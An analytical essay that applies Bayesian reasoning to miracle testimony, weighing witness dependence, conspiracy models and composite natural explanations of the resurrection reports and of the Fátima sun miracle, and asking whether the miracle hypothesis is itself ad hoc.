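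The McGrews think it is. When one witness dies for his claim, the others have reason to be frightened, and they are more likely to give way if they know the claim is false. If the witnesses instead encouraged each other to stand firm, that also makes better sense on the assumption that they were telling the truth, since another liar's stubbornness gives a liar little reason to die. Someone who had only a vague vision would probably also ignore his friends' urging once his life was in danger.

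These are reasonable points about how people behave, but they cannot make up for a shared cause. Suppose each testimony has a probability of 0.5 given the resurrection and 0.0005 without it. Even if the testimonies were completely dependent given the resurrection, so that all 13 men testified or none did, the first ratio would be only 0.5/0.5¹³, or 4,096. A shared cause with a probability of 10⁻⁹ makes the second ratio at least 10⁻⁹/0.0005¹³, which is more than 10³³. The corrected Bayes factor is then no more than about 500 million. The first ratio can never be very large because each testimony is already fairly probable given the resurrection, which leaves little room for dependence to raise their joint probability.

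### Blais's two models

Blais challenged the McGrews' multiplication with two simplified models. McGrew criticised both in *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence* (December 2025). In the first model, two testimonies are either entirely independent or so closely connected that one guarantees the other. McGrew accepts the mathematics but says real evidence is almost never like this.

The second model is meant to allow for partial dependence. Let d be the probability of each testimony given the miracle M, and b its probability given not-M. After the first testimony, Blais gives the second these probabilities:

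P(D2|M and D1) = d + α(1 − d)

P(D2|not-M and D1) = b + α(1 − b)

Blais calls α the degree of dependence, which runs from 0 (complete independence) to 1 (complete dependence), and uses the same value under both hypotheses. Small values of α change the total greatly. The next table applies the formula to 13 witnesses, with d = 1 and b = 0.001.

| α | Bayes factor for each witness after the first | Total for 13 witnesses |
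| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10³⁹ |
| 0.001 | 500 | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

McGrew says that the formula misuses the theorem of total probability, the rule for averaging over different possibilities. The weights in that average should be the probabilities that the testimonies are independent and that they are not. She takes α to be the probability of the second testimony if the two are dependent. On that reading, the formula uses 1 − d where it should use the probability of dependence. Setting α to 0 would also mean that dependence makes the second testimony impossible, which is the opposite of what Blais intends.

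But the formula can be rearranged:

d + α(1 − d) = (1 − α) × d + α × 1

This is a proper average with weights of 1 − α and α. With probability α the first testimony guarantees the second, and otherwise it has no effect. "Degree of dependence" is ambiguous, but only this reading fits Blais's statement that α = 0 means independence. So the algebra is sound, but for two witnesses the rearranged formula is the same as the all-or-nothing model. Blais therefore claims more support than he has when he says in his 2026 reply that two different models gave the same intuitive answer and that this gives him confidence in it.

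McGrew's second criticism, that Blais assumes the testimonies are equally dependent under both hypotheses, is correct. The relevant comparison is between how strongly the testimonies are connected given M and given not-M. She adds that using the same α for both doesn't make the dependence equal. If d is 0.5, b is 0.0005 and α is 0.1, the first testimony raises the probability of the second from 50% to 55% given the miracle, but from 0.05% to about 10% without it. A sceptic can reply that a shared cause would produce this sort of imbalance, but must then argue for that cause instead of building its effect into the formula.

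Her third criticism is that Blais leaves out negative dependence, in which one item of evidence makes another less likely. A disease may cause either a fever or a rash but seldom both, so a doctor who finds both in one patient has evidence against that disease. Similarly, if the disciples were lying, the execution of one might have made the others less likely to persist. Blais's formula cannot represent this. However, negative dependence among liars lowers only the probability of the testimony given that they were lying, not its probability given a shared cause in which the witnesses were sincere.

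The second model also has a fault that favours the McGrews. Because α stays the same, each new witness multiplies the total by the same amount, and the total grows without limit. With a real shared cause, each new report makes that cause more probable, given that there was no miracle, so later witnesses add less and less.

Blais admits he had not known of McGrew's published work on dependence, but says the McGrews still multiply naively in their 2009 paper, as young-earth creationists do when they try to disprove evolution. He ignores several pages in which the McGrews explain why they think multiplication understates their case.

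### Varied evidence

McGrew argues that the evidence for the resurrection is varied, and that varied evidence is hard to explain by a single cause unless the event really happened. In her example, if a real apple is on the table, what someone sees, feels and tastes will agree. Someone hallucinating might see an apple without feeling one, which is why Macbeth reaches for the dagger he sees. When touch confirms sight, hallucination becomes a much less probable explanation.

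She applies this to the disciples by asking which single causes could account for everything they said and did. A plot to deceive would explain why their stories agreed, but not why they persisted when they faced death. Grief or religious excitement might explain a vision, but the disciples claimed to have touched Jesus, eaten with him and talked with him in groups, over forty days. The McGrews argue that hallucinations would have had to fit together, so that each man saw the others responding to the same imaginary person, and then stop for everyone at about the same time.

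Varied evidence is the right kind of answer to the problem of a shared cause, because it raises the upper limit on the Bayes factor if that cause would be unlikely to produce all of it. Suppose that, without a resurrection, there was one chance in 10,000 that the disciples agreed to lie. If the plot was certain to produce all the evidence, the Bayes factor can be at most 10,000. If there was only one chance in 100,000 that the plotters would have kept up their story under threat, the limit rises to a billion.

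But evidence that makes one shared cause improbable may not make another any less probable. If lying contributes 10⁻⁹ to the probability of the evidence given no miracle, and sincere error contributes 10⁻⁶, the Bayes factor still cannot exceed about a million. The disciples' willingness to die counts against lying much more than against sincere error. Reports that they ate with Jesus and touched him count against sincere error, but only if the disciples themselves gave those reports. If such details entered the story later, as Blais supposes, a composite explanation, in which a vision was followed by embellishment, might account for both the disciples' persistence and the details.

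### How long would a conspiracy last?

One shared cause is simple enough to model in some detail. Nathan Rockwood (2025), in *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?*, adapts a method that David Grimes devised for testing modern conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If each of n conspirators has a probability p of giving the secret away in any year, the probability that at least one of them does so within t years is

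1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Rockwood considers a conspiracy "expected to fail" once this probability reaches 95%. If a conspiracy was expected to fail but nobody confessed, he counts the silence as a reason to reject the theory.

His lower estimate is 16 witnesses, made up of eleven apostles, James, Paul and three women at the tomb. His higher estimate of 23 adds two more women, the two disciples on the road to Emmaus, the two candidates to replace Judas, and Stephen. He sets p at 1% and reduces the number of witnesses each year, using an estimate of how long people lived in the Roman Empire. With 23 witnesses, the conspiracy would be expected to fail in 17 years, and with 16 in 28 years. (The yearly numbers of survivors that he prints for the smaller group actually reach 95% only after 30 years.)

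The 1% rate is the weakest input. Grimes used a rate as low as 0.0004% for modern conspiracies, but Rockwood argues that this is much too low for people who talked constantly about what they had seen and faced hostile questions. This is plausible, but he supports the 1% only by comparison with an imaginary secret club. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of a confession from the smaller group within 30 years would be only about 26%. Rockwood also assumes that news of a confession would have reached us, because Christianity's opponents would have used it.

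Even with Rockwood's own figures, his model gives much weaker evidence than the McGrews' calculation might suggest. Silence has a 5% probability if the witnesses were conspiring and nearly 100% if they were sincere, so it favours sincerity by a factor of about 20. This is useful evidence, but it could not by itself overcome a strong reason to suspect fraud. The model also assumes that each conspirator decides independently whether to confess. Rockwood defends this assumption by noting that police question suspects separately, but the disciples were not kept apart. If there was a 20% chance that the group was so close-knit that nobody would ever talk, the probability of silence under conspiracy would rise to about 24%, and the factor would fall to about four.

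Rockwood also relies on Habermas for the claim that scholars almost unanimously accept that the disciples reported seeing the risen Jesus. The McGrews withdrew their endorsement of Habermas's research two months after Rockwood's article appeared. Rockwood supports a more modest claim by citing the sceptical scholar Bart Ehrman as agreeing that some of the disciples said they had seen Jesus alive. But "some" may be far fewer than 16. With six witnesses at the same 1% rate, a conspiracy would not reach the 95% threshold even after 25 years.

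As Rockwood says, the model tests only whether the witnesses were sincere. People who honestly but wrongly believed that they had seen Jesus would have had nothing to confess, so their silence is equally probable whether they were mistaken or right. To rule out a mistake, Rockwood cites the eighteenth-century clergyman William Paley, who pointed out that the witnesses said they had seen Jesus several times, by day and by night, and had touched him and eaten with him. That argument depends on the details in the Gospels, and the mathematics of conspiracies adds no support to it.

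## How well do composite natural explanations of miracle reports hold up?

If the disciples honestly but wrongly believed that they had seen Jesus after his death, a sceptic has to explain why they believed it, and perhaps why the tomb was empty. Most of the older natural explanations explain only one of these, so recent sceptics have combined several causes. Sceptics have done the same with the miracle that a large crowd reported at Fátima, Portugal, in 1917.

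### Single explanations of the resurrection reports

In 1907 Kirsopp Lake suggested that the women went to the wrong tomb in the half-light. In *The Argument from Miracles*, the McGrews agree that this would easily explain why they found a tomb empty. But Luke says the women had seen where the body lay. Lake's suggestion also doesn't explain why nobody pointed out the right tomb later, or why people said they had met Jesus.

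Another theory concerns Joseph of Arimathea, who buries Jesus in all four Gospels. Joseph Klausner, and more recently Jeffery Lowder, proposed that Joseph of Arimathea put the body in his own tomb only because the Sabbath was about to begin, and moved it afterwards. The McGrews call the theory's treatment of Joseph "strikingly ad hoc". Its defenders rely on the Gospels for his existence and his tomb, but Lowder sets aside Matthew's statement that he was a disciple, and both Klausner and Lowder add a second burial that no source records. The McGrews also ask why Joseph never spoke up. If he opposed the new movement, he could have embarrassed it by describing the reburial, and if he supported it, he had no reason to let his friends risk their lives for a mistake.

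| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves out | The McGrews' rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tomb | The report of an empty tomb | The appearances, and why nobody corrected the mistake | Highly improbable from the start |
| Reburial by Joseph | The empty tomb | The appearances, and Joseph's silence | Very implausible and ad hoc |
| Hallucination | The disciples' sincere belief that they had seen Jesus | The empty tomb | The best natural explanation of the disciples' testimony, but with a tiny prior |
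| Fraud | The empty tomb and the stories of appearances | Why the disciples were willing to die | Makes the evidence extremely improbable |

Only fraud explains both the empty tomb and the appearances by itself, and it is the hardest explanation to reconcile with the disciples' sincerity. Carrier avoids this conflict by separating the thieves from the witnesses. He suggests that one or two followers took the body to make it look as though God had carried Jesus up to heaven, then kept quiet out of shame. The McGrews object that this does not explain the appearances. The theft alone does not, but a sceptic can add hallucinations to account for them.

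The McGrews give hallucination such a low probability because the hallucinations they consider include shared meals and conversations among a dozen people, repeated for more than a month. Brief hallucinations, such as a widow hearing her dead husband's voice, are common. The prior probability of a hallucination therefore depends on how much of the evidence it has to explain.

### Fodor's model

James Fodor, an Australian sceptic, prepared a combined explanation of the resurrection reports for a debate in Melbourne. In *The Resurrection of Jesus*, Fodor (2016) accepts that there was probably an empty tomb, and that the disciples had experiences that convinced them Jesus had risen. He calls his explanation the RHBS model, for reburial, hallucination, biases and socialisation.

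| Component | What Fodor thinks happened | Outside evidence he gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reburial | Joseph moved the body after the Sabbath | Jewish law required burial on the day of death, criminals had separate graves, and rabbinic texts mention temporary tombs |
| Individual hallucinations | One or more of the women saw or heard Jesus | In a study of bereaved elderly people, about a third reported seeing, hearing and talking to the dead person |
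| Group experiences | The women's reports led the disciples to expect something similar | Crowds have reported apparitions of Mary, and a flying saucer over an Australian school in 1966 |
| Biases in memory | Retelling made the accounts more alike and more impressive | In one experiment, 76% of participants came to remember film of a sinking ship that did not exist |
| Socialisation | Loyalty to the group discouraged doubt | In a review of 13 religious groups whose prophecies had failed, 12 survived the failure |

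Individual hallucinations have good independent support. If each of ten close followers independently had a 30% chance of hallucinating, the chance that at least one would is 97%. The true rate may be lower, since Fodor's study concerned elderly people and the disciples had lost a teacher. But even at 5% each, the chance is 40%.

The evidence for group experiences is weaker. In one study that Fodor cites, people spent 50 minutes in a featureless room after a mild suggestion that they might feel something unusual, and many reported odd sensations. Such sensations are very different from a group of friends' experience of meeting a dead man. Fodor also quotes the psychologist Donovan Rawcliffe, who thought that people in an excited crowd can have similar hallucinations and that their accounts grow more alike when they compare notes. The McGrews also cite Rawcliffe, but they reply that comparing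 notes cannot explain experiences as detailed as those in the Gospels.

They add that the disciples were grieving and frightened, and did not believe the women. Fodor answers that people who describe paranormal experiences often begin by saying how sceptical they had been, because this makes their story more convincing. If he is right, the Gospels' statements about the disciples' doubts are weak evidence of what the disciples expected. Stephen Smith argues in a preprint that bereavement hallucinations and collective delusions could explain the appearances just as well as the traditional account does. But even if these explanations make the evidence equally probable, their prior probability still has to be estimated.

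Memory research shows that people can influence each other's memories. In a debate with Akin, transcribed in *Did Jesus Rise from the Dead?* (Akin 2025), Fodor says that 36% of participants remembered, on their own, seeing a nonexistent film of a shipwreck. The figure rose to 76% when they met somebody who claimed to have seen it. But the shipwreck was real, and a false memory of having breakfast with a dead friend might be much harder to produce than a false memory of seeing film of a real disaster.

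Reburial has the least support. The rabbinic texts show that people sometimes used temporary tombs, and John says Joseph's tomb was nearby and time was short. This makes a temporary burial more probable, but Fodor admits in the debate that "we don't have specific evidence that the body was removed". Jimmy Akin, a Catholic apologist, says Jews normally left a body in its tomb for about a year and then collected the bones. He finds it hard to believe that Joseph would move a body at night, about a day after burying it. Fodor suggests Joseph's family may have objected to his using their expensive tomb. This is possible, but it adds another assumption without evidence.

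A burial record or an early text about Joseph could change this assessment. So could a larger collection of cases from the period showing how often people moved bodies soon after burial, because it would give the reburial a prior that does not depend on the Gospels.

### What the combination costs

Fodor treats his components as causally linked rather than as separate accidents. In the debate he says that grief and the empty tomb led people to expect something, which made hallucinations more likely. Reports of the hallucinations raised expectations further and led to group experiences. The disciples' memories of these experiences, together with the empty tomb, then produced the belief that Jesus had risen bodily.

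Reburial therefore makes the later parts more probable, but they give no independent reason to expect a reburial. Akin also points out that Fodor needs a fifth part, in which news of the reburial either does not reach the disciples or does not convince them. If each of the five parts has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 20% each, it is about 3 in 10,000. Akin offers these numbers only as illustrations and notes that dependence between the parts would change the result.

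The next table uses different invented figures. Each is the chance that the part in its row is true if there was no resurrection and the parts above it are true.

| Part of the explanation | Chance given the parts above |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody moved the body before Sunday morning | 2% |
| The disciples did not hear of it, or did not believe it | 50% |
| At least one follower had a vivid experience of Jesus | 80% |
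| This led to group experiences | 20% |
| Memory and social pressure turned these into a firm belief in a bodily resurrection | 50% |

The product is 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Better evidence about bereavement could at most raise the third figure to 100%, which would increase the product by only a quarter. But evidence that people often moved bodies after a hasty burial could raise the first figure to 20% and make the explanation ten times as probable. Much of the research Fodor cites supports parts of the model that were already fairly probable.

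The first row refers to "somebody" because Fodor's list of assumptions requires only that the body left the tomb before the women arrived. Joseph is his preferred candidate, but the theft by pious followers that Carrier describes would also fit. Showing that Joseph is an unlikely candidate therefore refutes only one version of the model.

Akin says logic guarantees that a composite theory is less likely than a single one, but this is guaranteed only when the single theory is one of the composite's parts. If the resurrection had a prior of one in a million, the story in the table would be 800 times as probable as the resurrection. Akin would reject that prior because he thinks ghosts and other paranormal events are fairly common.

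He also recommends trying normal explanations first and accepting a paranormal one if all of those have problems. Fodor rightly replies that we should compare how plausible the explanations are, because a normal explanation with problems may still be more plausible than a paranormal one.

### The Minimal Witnesses model

Paul Ens, a former evangelical who runs the YouTube channel Paulogia, avoids many of these problems by accepting fewer facts. *The “Minimal Witnesses” Naturalistic Hypothesis* (Ens, 2024) describes twelve events that he thinks are enough to explain the rise of Christianity.

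The Romans crucified Jesus, an apocalyptic preacher, and his followers never learned where his body went. Most of them then disappeared from history. Peter, in his grief, became convinced that Jesus had appeared to him, perhaps because of a hallucination. Jesus's brother James joined Peter's movement, as perhaps did John. Paul, who had been persecuting the movement, later had a vision of his own. Believers passed on stories about Jesus to win converts, the stories grew, and decades later people who had never met Jesus or Peter wrote them down. (The remaining events include Paul's disagreements with Peter, occasional persecution, and the legalisation of Christianity by Rome.)

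Ens's model therefore requires only that two people had mistaken experiences of Jesus. He says that the empty tomb, the group appearances and the suffering of the other witnesses are "not facts to be explained", because they are part of the legend. The model doesn't require a reburial, silence from Joseph or shared hallucinations.

Peter's experience has the same support as Fodor's individual hallucinations. Ens cites research in which 30% to 60% of bereaved people had some experience of the dead person, though these figures include dreams and vivid memories. Paul's vision is harder to explain, because Paul was not grieving for Jesus. Ens suggests that Paul's guilt over persecuting Christians caused a breakdown. The McGrews had already criticised the nineteenth-century theologian David Friedrich Strauss for a similar theory, in which Paul's doubts and guilt combined with a thunderstorm. They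 say Strauss invented all three.

Ens has better evidence when he points out that Paul reports other visions in his letters, which suggests that Paul was prone to them. Fodor cites a medical article that attributes Paul's conversion to epilepsy because of the bright light, the fall and the temporary blindness. But the diagnosis is unreliable if those details are, and they come from Acts, which Fodor says we should treat with caution because its author wrote after Paul's death.

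The claim that the followers did not know where the body was conflicts with all four Gospels. Ens argues that the Romans would have left the body on the cross or the priests would have put it in a graveyard for criminals. He says an honourable burial by the council that had condemned Jesus would be "nearly as implausible as a resurrection". This is a great exaggeration, since at least one crucified man received a proper burial. Archaeologists have found his bones in a family tomb near Jerusalem. The McGrews, replying to a similar theory, also doubt that Mark would have invented a burial by a member of that council, since this raises awkward questions for the story.

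The greatest difficulty for Ens is a list of appearances in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, written about twenty years after the crucifixion. Paul says that Jesus appeared to Peter, the twelve, more than 500 people and James. The McGrews say that almost all scholars think Paul was quoting an older creed. If the group appearances were a legend, it grew while Peter and James were still alive, and Paul, who had met them both, repeated it. This is less probable than a legend growing over fifty years among strangers, though it is possible, especially if Paul and Peter seldom discussed such things, as Ens believes.

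A first-century letter in which one of the twelve described a group appearance would be strong evidence against the model, while an early creed that named only Peter would support it.

### Which facts need explaining?

Fodor and Ens assign different penalties to composite natural explanations partly because they are explaining different evidence. Fodor answers a popular argument from a short list of "minimal facts". In Gary Habermas and Michael Licona's version, these are Jesus's death by crucifixion, the disciples' sincere belief that he had appeared to them, the conversions of Paul and James, and the empty tomb. The McGrews use much more detailed evidence, an approach they call "maximal data".

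| Evidence to explain | What a natural explanation needs |
| --- | --- |
| Peter and Paul believed they had seen Jesus, and their movement grew | Two mistaken experiences and some successful preaching |
| The minimal facts | Also an empty tomb, similar beliefs among the other disciples, and a reason for James to join |
| The disciples claimed to have had the experiences described in the Gospels | Also a source for claims of shared meals, touching and group conversations over forty days |

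The McGrews get most of their enormous Bayes factor from the last row. Fodor says the disciples' first memories may have differed from the Gospel scenes, which he thinks developed later. He notes, for example, that only John tells the story of Thomas touching Jesus's wounds. If the disciples told such stories themselves, Fodor has to attribute much more to hallucination and false memory. He points out that people also report physical contact with aliens, but his evidence for group experiences on this scale is thin.

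Blais says it is "a bit disingenuous" to criticise Fodor and Ens for leaving out the detailed scenes, because they were answering the minimal facts argument. That is fair as a point about the debate, but a complete natural explanation has to account for how the scenes got into the Gospels. Ens says they are legends, so he needs to estimate how probable it is that such legends would arise.

McGrew and Christopoulos reject the legend theory because they accept what they call the historical reportage model, which holds that the Gospel writers were honest and close to the facts. They support it with ordinary details that the writers got right. For instance, the French critic Alfred Loisy thought John had given the pool of Bethesda five porches to symbolise the five books of the law, but excavations later found four colonnades around the pool and a fifth across the middle. Such discoveries are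 much better evidence about John's knowledge of Jerusalem than about what the disciples claimed, because someone who knew the city well could still have repeated a legend.

Blais mainly objects that apologists establish the Gospels' reliability from ordinary details and then don't reconsider it when they reach the miracles. He did reconsider the reliability of the astronomer at the party. McGrew replies that she uses the Gospels only to find out what the witnesses claimed, and "that's not a miracle for them to claim".

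A calculation shows what each of them gets right. Suppose that, after checking the ordinary details, we are 90% sure that a Gospel accurately reports what the disciples claimed. If there was no resurrection, suppose the chance that they would claim to have eaten with Jesus and touched him is one in 10,000. If the Gospel is not accurate in this way, suppose there is a one in 100 chance that it would contain these scenes anyway, whether or not there was a resurrection. Then, if there was no resurrection, the chance of finding the scenes in the Gospel is

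0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

Most of this comes from the second term. So if there was no resurrection, finding these scenes should lower our confidence in the Gospel's accuracy from 90% to about 8%. McGrew is right that people can claim to have seen a miracle when none happened, but she also argues that the disciples would have been extremely unlikely to make these claims without a resurrection. If there was no resurrection, then the less likely the disciples were to make these claims, the more likely it is that the Gospel misreports what they said.

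Suppose the disciples had a 50% chance of making the claims if there was a resurrection. Someone who treats the Gospel's accuracy as certain gets a Bayes factor of 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000. Someone who lets it vary gets 0.451/0.00109, or about 414. The scenes still favour the resurrection, but the Bayes factor is only about a twelfth as large.

Readers can apply the same likelihoods correctly and still reach different views of the Gospel, depending on how probable they thought the resurrection was beforehand. Someone who gave it a 50% chance before reading these scenes would end up more than 99% sure that the Gospel reports the claims accurately, while someone who gave it one chance in a million would end up at about 8%. So Blais is wrong if he thinks that everyone must come to distrust the Gospel.

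### The sun at Fátima

In 1917 three children in Fátima said that the Virgin Mary was visiting them on the 13th of each month and would perform a miracle on 13 October. *Things I Learned from the Fatima Discourse™*, a blogger's summary of the recent dispute, puts the crowd that day at about 70,000. *Waiting For The Miracle*, by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at nearly 100,000. Witnesses said that the sun danced, hovered and flashed different colours.

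Many witnesses to the sun miracle lived well into the age of newspapers and photography, so hardly anyone doubts that large numbers of people reported it. A sceptic therefore cannot attribute the whole story to legend, as Ens does with the group appearances. The natural explanation most people discuss combines the effects of staring at the sun, thin cloud that made staring easier, and the crowd's expectation of a miracle.

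The best support for a composite natural explanation of the Fatima sun miracle comes from similar events elsewhere. *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (Alexander, 2025) describes one at a church in Lubbock, Texas, on 15 August 1988, when about 10,000 people had come for the Feast of the Assumption. One woman saw the sun pulsate, spin, change colour, and seem to come down towards the earth and go back. She looked straight at it for about 15 minutes without harming her eyes. Alexander reports that two thirds of the people there saw the sun spin. He has found at least ten such events, including one at a Buddhist temple.

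One especially informative detail is that a third of the crowd at Lubbock saw no spinning. If an object in the sky had really been spinning, nearly everyone there should have seen it, but an effect in the eye or brain can easily differ from one person to the next. The Buddhist case also makes it harder to treat every sun miracle as a sign that Catholicism is true, although a believer could accept Fátima and reject the others.

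If an illusion can affect two thirds of a crowd, a crowd of 70,000 would include more than 45,000 witnesses. The illusion would be a shared cause of their reports, so we can learn little from the size of the crowd about whether a miracle took place. Whether such an illusion exists matters much more.

Alexander concluded that the sun miracles were probably a very unusual illusion, but he found it wildly implausible that nobody had noticed it before, given how many people have stared at the sun. In *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* he reports that two readers pointed him to fire kasina, a Buddhist practice in which people meditate on a flame and see moving shapes and colours. He quotes an experienced meditator who says that recent conditioning probably influences what people see, and who describes producing dragons of exactly the shape and colour he wanted.

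This is independent evidence for both the visual effect and the role of expectation. But the meditator was on a retreat and had practised for a long time, while most of the crowd at Fátima had presumably never tried anything like it. This evidence makes the illusion less mysterious, but it doesn't show that thousands of beginners would see it within minutes.

Cloud is a more ordinary assumption, since it often makes the sun comfortable to look at. The report from Lubbock suggests that it may not be necessary. The physicist and priest Stanley Jaki proposed, more specifically, that ice crystals in the air over Fátima had formed a kind of lens. This would explain why a whole crowd saw the same thing, but it has little support from the other sun miracles, where people in the same place saw different things. A sceptic who adds the lens to explain Fátima has to accept a lower prior for the resulting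 explanation.

### Muse's additional evidence

Ethan Muse, a Catholic writer, defends the miracle with evidence that an illusion would not easily explain. According to *A Clash of Titans*, which introduces his debate with the philosopher Dustin Crummett, Muse argues that the children predicted the date, that wet clothes and ground dried unusually fast, that people far from the crowd saw the miracle, and that photographs show a second source of light. He also appeals to the lack of glare.

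The prediction is less impressive than it first appears, because it brought the crowd to Fátima and gave them a reason to look at the sun. On the natural explanation, it therefore helped to cause the reports. If such crowds reported a miracle half the time, the prediction's success would favour a real miracle by at most 2 to 1, but if they did so one time in 1,000, it could favour one by up to 1,000 to 1. We cannot tell from Alexander's ten or more cases which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody has counted the crowds that stared at the sun and saw nothing unusual.

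*Your Lady of Fatima*, a reply to Muse, argues that he has not ruled out a psychological and social explanation of the six apparitions the children reported. Such an explanation has some independent support, since many people have reported visions that the Catholic Church itself does not accept. But it doesn't explain what the crowd saw.

The other items are harder for a sceptic to explain. Thin cloud may account for the lack of glare, but an illusion caused by staring at the sun can't explain why wet clothes dried, so a sceptic has to say that witnesses exaggerated how wet they had been or how quickly they dried. People do exaggerate, but the sceptic has added this assumption to explain Fátima. Distant witnesses would be a serious problem if they were not expecting anything and described the event before hearing about it from others. If they gave their accounts years later, or were watching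 the sky because they knew of the prediction, the illusion could explain them too. It also matters who saw nothing. When people reported a sun miracle at Ghiaie, in northern Italy, in 1944, no reports came from Milan, a city of more than a million people with a clear line of sight to the area.

Alexander described his explanation as "very tenuous", and Muse replied that it fails when compared with the data. The visual effect and the influence of expectation have enough outside support to withstand that criticism. The explanations of the drying and the distant witnesses have much less outside support, and each makes the composite explanation less probable if the evidence requires it.

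Some of this can still be investigated. The date, time and place determine where the sun was, so anyone with good copies of the photographs can compare its position with the shadows. Clear shadows from a second light high in the sky would count heavily against an illusion. At Conyers, Georgia, where pilgrims also reported sun miracles, a sceptics' group let more than 200 people look at the sun through a solar filter, and none saw anything unusual. This fits the idea that the effect depends on dazzling light, but the test would have been better if the same people had also reported what they saw without the filter. Since staring at the sun can damage the eyes, an experimenter could use a bright lamp instead and tell only half the volunteers to expect it to spin.

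## Is the miracle hypothesis itself ad hoc?

A sceptic who thinks the crowd at Fátima saw an illusion must also explain why their wet clothes dried. Believers need added assumptions too. Supposing that God worked a miracle there gives us no particular reason to expect a dancing sun, and Jesus could have risen from the dead without appearing to anyone. A believer who claims that the resurrection makes the evidence almost certain has already assumed something about what God wanted.

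The likelihood of the evidence given the resurrection, P(E|R), is therefore a weighted average over the things Jesus might have done after rising, just as P(E|not-R) is a weighted average over the alternatives to R. Suppose the evidence is that Jesus's followers and a few other people claimed to have met him, while nobody else in Jerusalem did. The figures in the next table are invented.

| What Jesus did, if he rose | Weight | Chance of the evidence | Contribution |
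| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeared to his followers and a few others | 20% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Appeared openly to the whole city | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Left the earth without appearing to anyone | 30% | 0.1% | 0.0003 |

The total is about 0.1. Someone who uses 50% as the likelihood has assumed the first row, and should use a prior only a fifth as large. If the evidence has a one-in-a-million chance without a resurrection, the Bayes factor for R is about 100,000, not 500,000. Most believers could easily accept that reduction. But a sceptic may think that a God who wanted people to believe would have let Pilate and the priests see Jesus as well. If the first row has a weight of only 0.1% and the weight it loses goes to the second, the Bayes factor falls to about 1,500.

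Some defenders of the miracle hypothesis argue for the probability they give the evidence if the hypothesis is true, instead of assuming it. According to a review of *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Swinburne devotes part of the book to arguing that the evidence is not too improbable if Jesus was God incarnate.

### A God who wanted exactly this

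The philosopher Elliott Sober found a similar gap in design arguments, which infer a designer from features of living things such as the eye. The probability of the human eye, if there was a designer, depends on what the designer wanted and was able to make. Anyone can raise that probability to 1 by adding that the designer wanted precisely this eye, but a believer in pure chance can do the same by adding that chance produced precisely this eye.

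Sober therefore accepts an auxiliary only if we have a reason to believe it that does not depend on the observation or on the hypothesis under test. Without the restriction on using the observation, we could rescue any hypothesis H. Once we have observed O, we know that either H is false or O is true, and adding that statement to H guarantees O.

Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan replied in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011) that Sober's restriction is too strict because it excludes everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. An archaeologist who digs up a carved stone may have no idea what it was for and still be right to infer that somebody carved it. Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument fails instead because it conflicts with the evidence and does not unify the facts it is supposed to explain.

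Bayes' theorem supports a milder restriction than Sober's. A believer may use an auxiliary assumption that has no independent support, but must give it the probability that was justified before the observation. If a designer could equally well have wanted any of a million different eyes, the assumption that the designer wanted this one has a low prior, which cancels the gain in likelihood, as it did for the gremlin and the coin.

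Blais makes a related charge against McGrew and Christopoulos, who argue that a miracle is much more probable if theism is true than if atheism is. He points out that many versions of theism involve no miracles. Ignoring those versions, he says, replaces theism with "miracle-making-theism", and he calls the argument circular. McGrew and Christopoulos answer that they may take perfect-being theism, the view that God is perfect, as their hypothesis. Blais agrees, as long as they define it well.

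"Circular" is too strong. The possibility that God works no miracles lowers the average probability of a miracle under theism, but that average may still be far higher than the probability under atheism. Suppose theism has a prior of 50%, 1% of that 50% belongs to versions in which God works miracles, and one particular miracle has a chance of one in 1,000 under those versions. The average probability of that miracle under theism is then one in 100,000.

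| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of this miracle | Prior × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is a God | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| There is a God who works miracles | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| There is a God who intends this miracle | 1 in 200,000 | 100% | 1 in 200,000 |

A believer can start from any row and reach the same result. Blais has in mind the mistake of combining the 50% from the first row with the 100% from the last, which makes the miracle 100,000 times too probable.

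### Craig's criteria

The philosopher William Lane Craig, one of the best-known defenders of the resurrection, usually avoids such calculations. He argues by inference to the best explanation, comparing rival explanations on seven criteria adapted from the philosopher of history C. Behan McCullagh and accepting the one that does best. His hypothesis is that God supernaturally raised Jesus from the dead, and he offers it to explain the empty tomb, the appearances and the origin of the disciples' belief. In 2019 the philosophers Cavin and Colombetti granted him this evidence for the sake of argument, but replied that his hypothesis meets only the first criterion, which is that it must imply something observable.

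| Criterion | Craig | Cavin and Colombetti |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory scope and power | The resurrection explains all three facts and makes them extremely probable | It concerns only what happened to Jesus's body, and does not predict the appearances |
| Plausibility | Arguments for God's existence and Jesus's own claims make it plausible | It contradicts well-confirmed physics |
| Not being ad hoc | It adds one new supposition at most, that God exists | It needs several more, all of them fantastic |
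| Fit with accepted beliefs | No accepted belief counts against it | Physics counts against it as strongly as possible |

(The remaining criterion is that the hypothesis should beat its rivals by a wide margin.)

On explanatory power, Cavin and Colombetti observe that Craig spends nearly all his space on the weaknesses of the natural explanations and hardly any on how probable the evidence would be if he were right. His hypothesis covers nothing after the moment Jesus comes back to life, but the evidence includes detailed later scenes, such as the disciples watching Jesus eat fish. Stephen Davis, who defends Craig, agrees in *Craig on the Resurrection* (2020) that the stories go far beyond the bare hypothesis, but asks why that might be a problem. It is a problem because Craig needs those scenes to have a high probability, and the bare hypothesis gives them only an average one, as in the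 table of what Jesus might have done.

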